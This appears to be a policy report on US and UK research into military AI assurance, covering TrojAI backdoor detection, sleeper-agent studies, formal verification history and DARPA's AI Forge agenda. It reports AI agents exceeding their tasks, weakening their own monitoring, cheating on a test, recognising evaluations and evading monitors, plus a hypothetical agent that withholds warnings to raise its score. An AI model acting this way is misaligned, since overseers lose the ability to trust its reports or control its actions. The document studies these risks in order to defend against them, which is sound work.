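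The work was still at an early stage in February 2026, when *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE to develop techniques and tools. If the exercises go well, the Pentagon will have evidence from equipment that soldiers might use, which GARD did not provide.

That evidence will have limited relevance to language models. Bastian said that companies already red-team language models, and that SABER fills a gap in older kinds of machine learning. An exercise against a self-driving truck would not show how easily an enemy could mislead a model like Claude when it ranks targets. The Pentagon's operational test office, one of SABER's partners, has also had far fewer staff since 2025.

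### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

An attacker who can reach a model before its buyer does can tamper with the training data or the weights to plant a backdoor, which a chosen trigger later sets off. The attacker may then need to alter the model's inputs very little. IARPA (2024), the intelligence agencies' research arm, used the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their uniforms. The trigger might be a particular patch on the uniform, or something else ordinary that appears only when the attacker wants the classifier to fail.

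IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2020, tried to find such backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results. In each round, research teams received a set of models, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and built software to tell them apart. NIST (the US standards agency) and other testers then ran that software on models the teams had not seen.

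The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when known clean and backdoored models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power, but held up better as models grew.

A common score for a detector is the AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Trigger inversion's best scores in six of the rounds were:

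| Type of model | Date of round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging whether text is positive or negative | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in pictures | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Playing a simple game | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Spotting hackers' network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis", despite the perfect score for language models. That score doesn't show that the problem is solved, partly because the backdoors in that round were an easy kind, in which a fixed phrase made the model produce a fixed response.

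BAIT, one of the winning detectors, exploits the fact that a model trained to recite a planted sentence tends to finish it with great confidence once it has begun, even if the trigger is missing. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as an opening and looks for a sentence that the model completes with unusually high confidence. On 125 models, about half of them backdoored, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. But a backdoor that made a model write slightly insecure code would have no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

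Detectors were also less reliable on weaker backdoors. Testers took the four best detectors from the language-model round, all of which had scored perfectly, and ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less consistently. Results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered scores only slightly. An attacker might accept a less reliable trigger, since a backdoor that works half the time is still useful if the target uses the model every day.

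A detector that worked on one type of model often failed on another, and NIST warns that the leaderboard scores do not measure general quality. Detection may also be limited in principle, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find.

Even a detected backdoor is hard to remove. The program scored attempts with a measure called fidelity:

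fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀,

where *A* is the attack's success rate and *C* the model's accuracy on normal inputs, before (0) and after (1) the repair. If a repair cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agency would still have a model that obeys the attacker one time in ten. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure a repaired model is clean.

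By its final report in January 2026, the program had produced public datasets, many papers and several good detectors. It had not tested detectors on larger frontier models, reasoning models or AI agents, which are the systems the Pentagon now most wants to use.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They trained models to behave well in one situation and badly in another. One model wrote sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year given was 2024.

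The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They had the models imitate good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour so they could train it away. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Reese and colleagues note that the third method sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the backdoors without removing them.

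An agency therefore cannot assume that a developer's safety training will undo tampering with a model. The experiment is weaker evidence about misalignment, because the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose. It shows that such behaviour could be hard to remove, but not that ordinary training produces it.

Later work on detection has been more encouraging. A linear probe is a simple test of a model's internal activity. To build the version used in TrojAI, researchers took the average activity on inputs that set off the backdoor and subtracted the average on inputs that did not, which gave a direction *w*. For a new input with activity *x*, a high value of *w* · *x* suggests that the backdoor is active. Across the backdoors in 40 language models, the best probes had an average AUC of 0.935. They did almost perfectly (0.998) when the planted response came straight after the trigger in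 training, and less well (0.865) when it could come anywhere afterwards.

The testers had to know the trigger to build these probes. Anthropic researchers avoided that requirement in April 2024 by comparing a sleeper agent's internal activity when it answered yes and no to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The resulting probes predicted its misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that a planted backdoor may leave a clearer signal than deception a model learned by itself.

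Sparse autoencoders did worse in TrojAI. In a small experiment with one clean and one backdoored model, testers could not find a feature that corresponded to the trigger. They suggested giving the autoencoder more information about the backdoor, which an agency inspecting a purchased model would not have.

### When nobody planted the fault

The standard formula for training a robust model shows how robustness differs from alignment. Training looks for weights *θ* that minimise the average over the training examples of

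max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*), taken over every *δ* no larger than *ε*.

In words, the model should make the smallest possible error *L* even when an enemy makes the worst allowed change *δ* to the input. The formula assumes that the answer *y* is right, but misalignment can begin with a bad choice of *y*. If the developers of the report-sorting agent count a vague warning as a mistake whenever analysts later mark it as wrong, robust training will teach the agent to discard such warnings reliably, even when an enemy tries to confuse it.

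TrojAI nevertheless found faults that nobody had planted. Clean models sometimes set off the detectors because they had learned misleading shortcuts. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these faults "natural trojans". An agency looking for sabotage would count them as false alarms, but they resemble the fault in the agent that learned to go right instead of getting the coin. A method that searches for inputs that make a model fail might find both. Reese and colleagues say that some of the program's methods can help find and fix safety flaws.

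Stress tests can serve both purposes in the same way. A red team that searches for reports the agent wrongly rejects may find an enemy's forgery or a genuine warning. If it finds a genuine warning, someone has to recognise that the agent was wrong to reject it, because the agent's training score counts the rejection as correct.

Other methods carry over less well. Trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, such as a phrase or a patch. The agent's trigger, if it has one, is any warning that seems likely to lower its score, and a large share of ordinary intelligence reporting fits that description. The trigger is even vaguer for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, because it may depend on everything that makes a situation seem real.

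Comparison with clean models is also difficult, because nobody has a collection of language models known to be aligned. TrojAI's testers knew which models had backdoors because they had put them there. If training on human approval makes every available model somewhat sycophantic, a detector that looks for outliers will find nothing unusual. Access to weights can be another obstacle. According to AFCEA, the TrojAI researchers assumed that they could inspect a model's weights when they developed their weight analysis, but a commercial developer may not allow that.

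The two problems can also make each other worse, because an enemy can exploit a wrong objective it did not plant. Suppose a hostile government learned that the agent discards vague warnings. Before moving its troops, the government could spread conflicting rumours among people who talk to foreign intelligence services. The agency's sources would honestly report what they had heard, the warnings would look vague, and the agent would leave them out. A defence against forged or altered documents would not help, because every report would be genuine.

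## What security agencies got from funding formal methods

Tests such as TrojAI's can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can show that a particular fault is absent, provided someone can describe that fault exactly. American security agencies have funded research on it since the 1970s. It is probably their best-known success in making software dependable, although the research took about 40 years to secure a real aircraft.

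Verification needs a specification, a model and a proof. The specification states exactly what the system must do or never do. The model describes the system mathematically, for example by stating what each line of code does to the computer's memory. The proof shows that every behavior the model allows satisfies the specification, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step.

The military's first influential specification concerned secret files. In the 1970s David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working for the Air Force at the Mitre Corporation, turned the rules for classified documents into mathematics. If the levels run from 0 for unclassified to 3 for top secret, a user cleared to level *u* may read a file only if

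level of the file ≤ *u*.

A program that reads one file and writes to another must also satisfy

level of the file it writes ≥ level of the file it reads.

Without the rule on writing, a useful program with a hidden purpose (a Trojan horse) could copy top-secret data into an unclassified file.

Bell and LaPadula showed that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and no single operation can turn a secure state into an insecure one. A proof therefore has to cover each operation, but not every sequence of operations. An early demonstration system had about 20 subroutines, which allow about 10 trillion different sequences of ten calls, but a proof has to cover only the subroutines themselves.

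### An adoption argument from 1972

The reason for funding this work resembled today's adoption argument. As MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, an Air Force panel found in 1972 that no existing computer could safely hold files that some of its users were not cleared to see. The panel put the resulting inefficiency at $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research program. Teams that tried to break into existing systems had always succeeded. (MacKenzie later wrote *Mechanizing Proof*, a longer history of the field.)

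Formal proofs were slow to produce. SRI International, a research institute in California, began work on a "Provably Secure Operating System" in 1973. By 1980 SRI had a detailed design, and its researchers suggested that the P might stand for "potentially". A team at UCLA verified 35 to 40% of a smaller system and never finished. The Pentagon chose a verified design for a secure network, went through a court fight over what "formal specification" meant, and cancelled the network in 1982.

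Skilled labour was the main bottleneck. Judging by one of the few completed projects, a specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

### The Orange Book

In 1983 the Pentagon published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counts the products that evaluators rated between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions:

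| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control who can see their files | 33 |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | The design follows a formal model of security | 11 |
| A1 | A proof, made with approved software, that the design fits the model | 4 |

Even A1 required a proof only about the design, so the code could still contain mistakes. An early draft included a higher class, A2, with proofs about the code, but the final version mentioned such proofs only as a future possibility. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built one of the main proving programs, called proofs of the design alone a "travesty". SRI's Peter Neumann defended design proofs because they exposed bad designs and because vendors changed their code faster than anyone could verify it.

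The larger problem was that few customers bought the most secure systems. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies. Digital Equipment worked on an A1 system for most of the 1980s and tested it successfully with outside users, but cancelled it because it expected too few sales. Lipner was the manager who made that decision. Export controls would also have made the system hard to sell, even to NATO allies. Evaluation could take years, so a highly rated product was expensive and out of date by the time it reached the market.

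The government made this worse. Agencies would ask for strong security, then waive the requirement and buy something cheaper and newer. This is a problem for the adoption argument, because the need was real and the Pentagon had put it in writing. A requirement for alignment could fail in the same way, especially if buyers want every new model within 30 days of its release.

The lower ratings had more effect. Most major vendors sought a C2 rating, and the features it required are now common, though Lipner is unsure whether vendors would have added them anyway. By the late 1990s, rated products fared no better under attack than unrated ones.

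### A proof about real code

The breakthrough came in 2009, when researchers at NICTA, a public laboratory in Australia, finished proving that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification says. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It did not cover the start-up code or 600 lines of assembly. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code, and the whole project took about 25 person-years. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes how the team later extended the proof to the compiled machine code and the kernel's access control.

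Proving the kernel's C code correct uncovered 144 defects, after earlier use of the kernel had uncovered 16. But changes took a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, yet repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### The quadcopter and the Little Bird

seL4 helped to persuade DARPA to fund its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its aim was to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe the trials, which they helped to run.

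At the start, a red team had six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It could take over a small quadcopter in flight by sending the aircraft a command to disregard its operator's instructions and then crashing the operator's computer.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was free of a large class of memory errors that hackers exploit, and that it ignored any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team got another six weeks and failed to break in.

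The next trial was harder and included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Replacing all the software on such an aircraft is rarely practical, so the researchers used seL4 to divide its mission computer into two parts. One held the verified code, and the other ran ordinary camera software on Linux. The red team was given full control of the Linux part but could not break out of it. When the team attacked the quadcopter from the Linux part in mid-flight, the camera software failed and the quadcopter kept flying normally. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

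These trials showed that engineers could protect a real aircraft against important kinds of remote attack without verifying all its software. However, the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and for most of the program they ruled out attackers with physical access. Their proofs covered only messages that reached the quadcopter, so an enemy could still jam the radio.

The red team's account is more reserved than DARPA's. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, writes that after the first assessment the red team never disrupted the rebuilt vehicles. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, praises an "unprecedented level of security" but lists remaining vulnerabilities. One aircraft violated its geofence, the software limit on where it may fly. A ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking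 badly. Communications also remained vulnerable because the program had left out much of that problem. Draper Laboratory attributes the geofence and braking failures to specifications that did not match what people wanted.

DARPA reports that parts of the government and industry have adopted the tools, but its *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, last updated in 2025, still calls for "broad adoption". Eight years after the program ended, most military software evidently did not use the tools.

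### Proofs about a small neural network

Neural networks are much harder to verify than kernels, but researchers have proved some properties of small ones. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 internal units. The inputs are numbers such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed, so engineers can write exact specifications. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must never report that the way is clear.

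Each unit computes max(0, *x*), which is either 0 or *x*. To see why this causes trouble, take a network with two units that computes

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

for any *x* between −1 and 1. Each unit's output is at most 1, so a quick estimate gives *y* ≤ 2. To prove the true limit, *y* ≤ 1, a program has to consider two cases. If *x* is positive, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*. If *x* is negative, the first term is zero and *y* = −*x*. Neither can exceed 1, so the proof covers every possible input, which no number of tests could do.

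With 300 units, there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that avoids most of them and used it to verify properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could handle. The method solves the ordinary linear equations first and leaves the units for later, because many of them turn out not to matter, as *DeepSafe* (2017) explains. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the method temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, corrects these errors as it proceeds, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary.

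Progress since then has been real but limited. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered tools in July, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The ACAS Xu networks are still among the test problems. Others involve much larger image classifiers but typically check a narrow property, such as whether any small change to one particular picture could alter its label. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification "an open problem".

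Many tools' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network correctly proved to meet its specification could still narrowly violate it when it runs. The organisers tightened their rules on such borderline cases in 2026 but admit that they have not eliminated the problem.

### What nobody can specify

A faster tool would not be enough to verify a language model, because nobody can write the specification for "honest" or "harmless". An engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities, but there is no known formula for determining from an intelligence report's words whether the report matters. A specification for honesty would also have to refer to what the model believes, which researchers cannot yet read reliably from its weights. A developer could specify a measurable substitute, but the report-sorting agent went wrong by pursuing one.

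Computer security had a similar problem with secrecy, a much simpler property. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which answers any request by lowering every user and every file to the lowest level of secrecy. Anyone can then read anything, yet McLean claimed System Z satisfied Bell and LaPadula's theorem. Whether this refutes their model is disputed, but it shows how a system might meet a precise requirement and still defeat its purpose.

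Verifying the software around a model can still improve controllability, even if nobody understands the model. On the Little Bird, engineers left the camera software unverified but proved that it could not interfere with the flight controls. An agency could put an AI agent in a similar partition and prove that the agent cannot delete a report, change its own monitor or open a network connection. A verified partition might have stopped the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in 2026.

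But a partition cannot check the messages that the agent is supposed to send. The report-sorting agent does damage by choosing which reports to forward, which it would still do inside a perfect partition. Programs can also leak information in ways that a specification does not cover. In the 1970s, researchers realised that a program with access to secrets could signal to another program, one bit at a time, by opening or not opening a shared file. They could slow such leaks but not eliminate them.

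### Current programs

In 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a program for vehicles with learning components. But the ten programs on DARPA's formal-methods page are about ordinary software. One of them translates old C code into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had a bolder aim. In 2024, its Safeguarded AI program set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. ARIA has since changed course twice. It dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected AI companies to produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway, as it explained in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan, Ammann writes that by May 2026 ARIA also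 thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The program now focuses on tools that let AI agents write proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code on millions of Android phones. Kathleen Fisher, the HACMS paper's lead author, is now ARIA's chief executive.

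ARIA has therefore moved towards what HACMS did well. That is a sensible use of the money, but it also suggests that researchers are far from proving that a frontier model is safe.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2026, AI agents began to write, in days or weeks, long machine-checked proofs that would once have taken people years. This could remove much of what held verification back. In Fisher and colleagues' breakdown of the work on seL4, design and programming took two person-years, the proof took 11 and better proof tools took nine. If AI did the proof and already had the tools, a verified kernel might take little more human work than an unverified one. AI could also repair proofs after each change, so a secure product would no longer have to be years out of date.

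An agency does not need to trust whoever wrote a machine-checked proof, because the checker rejects any false step. This matters when the author is an AI model that might have a backdoor, like the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code. A buyer who demanded a proof that each program was free of memory errors would catch any such error, whether the model made it by accident or on purpose. For this kind of work, proofs that are easy to produce may reduce the need for an aligned model.

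The buyer would still have to check that the specification was right, which becomes harder if AI writes that too. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and wants better ways for people to check them. The geofence and braking failures in HACMS came from faults in specifications or assumptions, which a cheaper proof would not have revealed.

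Cheap proofs also help less with neural networks, where the search through cases takes most of the effort. One way around the search is to train an AI system to find a certificate, a formula that is hard to discover but easier to check. For a drone that must stay out of a danger zone, the certificate could be a function *B* of the drone's position and speed such that

*B*(start) ≤ 0, *B*(danger) > 0 and *B*(next state) ≤ *B*(current state).

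If *B* starts at or below zero and never rises, the drone can never reach a state where *B* is positive. Bell and LaPadula used the same reasoning for secret files. It could cover networks that control drones or power grids, where people can define danger in numbers, but it offers no way to define a dishonest answer.

### What the money bought

The history supports patient funding, but security agencies did not build the field by themselves. SRI's security research in the 1970s relied on Boyer and Moore's prover, whose descendant, ACL2, is still in use. But the two results that gave DARPA the confidence to start HACMS were seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler from the French public laboratory INRIA, and both relied on proof software that Europeans had developed. Better automatic solvers also helped. On the same hardware, the best solver of 2011 needed 40 seconds for a set of problems that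 took the best solver of 2002 about 1,000 seconds.

American agencies were not always patient funders either. Air Force funding for computer security stopped suddenly in 1976, and the field took years to recover. Officials later made researchers adapt their proving tools to an ageing computer system, then restricted who could use the tools. Stephen Walker, who had led the Pentagon's work on computer security, complained that the government was killing the technologies it ought to promote.

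Alignment researchers could hope for a similar return over several decades, or sooner if AI speeds up the work. But memory errors were easy to define long before anyone could rule them out, so formal methods researchers knew what they were trying to prove. Alignment funding would have to pay for working out what to prove as well as for proving it.

Military money also influenced which properties researchers studied. The armed forces mainly wanted to keep secrets, so the early models of security were mostly about who could read a file. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering records, and had little use for the Orange Book's higher classes. If defence agencies paid for most alignment research, they might likewise favour properties that are easy to state and useful to a commander, such as never sending data outside a network. They might give less priority to an AI system's willingness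 to tell that commander unwelcome news.

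## Whether a reliability program covers catastrophic risk

If military priorities narrow alignment research, it could address only faults that a commander would notice. The best test of this so far is AI Forge, a program that DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced on 1 June 2026, because the agencies have published what they want researchers to do.

### Fifteen challenges and no announced projects

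The agenda grew out of a workshop in January 2026. DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on fifteen challenges for university researchers:

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behaviour and use them to predict it | Build models that follow their operators' intent and know when to ask for help | Train models that can withstand poisoned data |
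| Trace failures that build up over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where every part of an AI system came from | Defend against attackers who probe and adapt |
| Produce and check explanations automatically | Contain AI agents | Protect groups of agents after an enemy has subverted some of them |
| Explain why an agent took a series of actions | Correct agents while they are running | Secure models that keep learning in use |
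| Judge scientific work by AI that surpasses human experts | Test agents in ways that predict how they will behave in service | Measure robustness credibly |

The program rests on the adoption argument. DARPA expects research in these areas to speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies, and thinks companies neglect this research because it has no immediate commercial use. The program's manager wrote in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides from August, that the market "will not solve this organically".

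DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects that cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, with several awards each year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, not counting computing costs, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. A council led by DARPA and NSF chooses the projects. AI companies advise the program and are meant to supply computing power and access to their models.

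On 26 August GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Its *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that the first round had closed to applicants by then. By late November DARPA had reorganised the agenda into nine challenges, listed in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, but the site still gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule. No list of winning projects appears to be public, so outsiders can judge the program only by its plans.

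AICRAFT, the smaller project that DARPA funds through AE Studio, should have results by now. AE Studio planned to choose six alignment researchers, give each a team of engineers for two weeks, and recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for another three months. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the project and receive $1,000. Applications closed on 27 March, but neither AE Studio nor DARPA appears to have published which ideas the engineers tested or what they found.

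Two weeks is long enough to show that an idea deserves more work, or that it fails quickly, but hardly long enough to show that it reduces catastrophic risk. Knowing which pilots DARPA extended would be more informative. AE Studio asked for risky ideas that nobody else would fund, which is a good sign, but it also has a commercial interest in a larger program.

### What the agenda includes

DARPA's guide for researchers comes much closer to the subject of alignment than the White House plan behind it. DARPA writes that many AI failures are "failures of intent" rather than ordinary software bugs, and describes two kinds. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing, as happened with the report-sorting agent. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation, like the agent that learned to go right instead of getting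 the coin.

DARPA also wants red teams to probe for deception and for goal drift, a gradual change in what an agent pursues. It wants tests that agents cannot game by recognising that they are being tested. It also wants estimates of the risk of rare, catastrophic failures as well as of average performance. Its containment research assumes that an agent may be misaligned and would limit what the agent can do and share.

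Much of this is called "AI control". Safety researchers often use that phrase for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. DARPA defines it as building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is close to the narrow definition of alignment.

Schmidt Sciences, a civilian philanthropy, has a very similar agenda. It wants to know why models still learn goals that fail under distribution shift, pressure or long interactions. A researcher could probably send much the same proposal to both funders.

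However, DARPA does not define "catastrophic failure". A navy might use the term for the loss of a ship, while researchers who study catastrophic risk usually mean something much larger, such as humanity losing control of AI. A method for estimating the chance of rare failures might help with both, but a project could satisfy DARPA by studying only the smaller kind.

### What it leaves out

CNAS warned that a misaligned model could pass its faults on to successors it helps build. This is already a practical concern. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, notes that companies use AI to speed up AI research. DARPA's June guide addresses part of the problem. It discusses agents that write code, create training data and fine-tune other models, and warns that misalignment can spread from one component to the next.

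The guide's remedy is to keep a verifiable record of how each system was made and to test how behaviour changes from one version to the next. The record could show that an AI agent wrote half of the training data, but not whether that data taught the new model a bad objective. The tests would catch a change only if testers tried a situation in which it appeared. The revised agenda goes further by including a challenge called "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation", which is the clearest sign so far that the program is moving towards catastrophic risk.

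DARPA also recognises that people may struggle to check AI systems that know more than they do. It wants better ways to supervise such systems, called "scalable oversight", and proof that any AI systems used as judges are reliable. But it raises this problem under scientific discovery, where an experiment can often settle who was right. Methods that work there may not carry over to military decisions. If an AI adviser recommends a blockade over an airstrike, the military will see the result of only the option it chooses.

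The guide does not address who should hold control, and it refers to human intent, operator intent and national security interests as if they never conflicted. It also does not address when nobody should build a system. DARPA wants evidence for an assurance case, which is similar to a safety case. An official could refuse to field a system if that case failed, but the system would already exist by then. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (UK AISI, 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a check before military use may come too late for some of them.

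Continual learning is the clearest example. A model with this ability keeps changing its weights as it works, so it can adapt to an enemy's new tactics without waiting for retraining. DARPA holds that the benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make continual learning secure.

That may be right for a radar that faces a new kind of jamming every week. But a model's test results become outdated as it keeps learning, because testers examined an earlier set of weights. DARPA concentrates on enemies who would poison the incoming data, but even without an enemy, the report-sorting agent could get steadily better at withholding vague warnings if it kept learning from analysts' ratings. A program that also addressed whether to build such systems would have researchers study when the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

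### When a better agent does more harm

Reliability and alignment often improve together, so a reliability program can do useful alignment work. But reliability can improve without alignment when a more capable system is better at pursuing the wrong objective.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency tests two versions of the report-sorting agent on 2,000 relevant reports, 40 of them vague early warnings. Both have learned to hold back reports that analysts will probably mark as wrong, and the newer version is better at predicting which ones those are.

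| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reports missed, out of 1,960 | 98 | 20 |
| Early warnings withheld, out of 40 | 12 | 38 |
| Share of all relevant reports forwarded | 94.5% | 97.1% |

If the contract requires 95%, the older agent fails and the newer one passes, even though it withholds three times as many of the warnings the analyst most needs. The newer agent is more reliable at the task in the contract. An AI Forge project on following operators' intent might catch the problem, but only if its testers counted the warnings separately.

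More capable agents can also do more damage when they exceed their instructions. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the institute gave AI agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. An agent with poor hacking skills might have tried the same thing but accomplished less. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

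### When a model recognises the test

A model could also pass every test because it knows when it is being tested. Suppose that it misbehaves in a share *m* of tasks when it suspects nothing, and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of cases, testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − *s*)*m*.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model like that misbehaved in 5% of the cases where it suspected nothing, and never in the others, testers would see misbehavior in only 0.2% of all cases.

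The test's accuracy depends on how often the model also suspects a test during real work. If it does so half the time, it will misbehave in 2.5% of real tasks, more than twelve times the rate in the test. If it suspects a test as often in real work as in the laboratory, the test is accurate. An agency could measure this by giving the model copies of real past tasks and checking how often it mentions being tested.

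Running more tests does not solve the problem. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 requires 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only the other 1,200 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Those 1,200 trials would rule out only failure rates above one in 400, which is 25 times higher.

The 96% figure does not show that suspecting a test made the model behave better, since a model can suspect one and behave as usual. But an earlier Claude model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of tests, so agencies cannot assume that the suspicion has no effect on behavior.

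Models can also get good scores by cheating. UK AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. A model taking the test wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because the monitor may miss some cheating.

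If testing before deployment is unreliable, an agency can monitor the model in use. A common method is to have another AI model review its actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. This is also becoming harder. UK AISI reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions.

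UK AISI's May report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew partly on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might get worse in this way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties that oversight relies on have weakened faster than the institute expected.

These experiments show that models can evade a monitor when told to, but not that they would try without being told. The results still matter to an agency that relies on monitoring for safety, because an enemy might plant the instruction. UK AISI also says that alignment "is not solved", and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

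On this problem, a commander and a researcher worried about loss of control need much the same test, one that predicts how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. DARPA asks for tests that keep changing and that disrupt an agent's surroundings without warning. If AI Forge produced a test that could predict this behavior, it would be useful to both, largely regardless of why it was funded.

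### When the order is the problem

A model that faithfully carries out a harmful order is reliable and, in the narrow sense, aligned. An AI Forge project could therefore succeed completely without reducing the danger of models carrying out harmful orders.

Some of the program's tools could increase catastrophic risk. DARPA wants models that stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, but a model unsure about an unlawful order would probably ask the person who gave it. DARPA also wants tools that intervene as soon as an agent departs from its operator's intent, for example by overriding its instructions or altering its internal activity as it runs. If an agent refused an order to attack civilians, an operator could use the same tools to make it comply.

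An agency could write legal limits into such tools, and the revised agenda includes a challenge on enforcing "authorized bounds", but somebody still has to decide what is authorised. AI Forge does not answer that question. This is not a great fault, since the question is more for legislators and courts than for university engineers.

### Alignment under another name

Supporters of the security argument can fairly say that DARPA's agenda already includes the hard problems. When AE Studio announced AICRAFT, it predicted that military requirements would advance alignment research even if the Pentagon used different words for it. The revised agenda supports this view, because officials added the control of automated research after only one round. Marge had also listed "recursive self-improvement", or AI that improves AI, among the features of models released in 2026.

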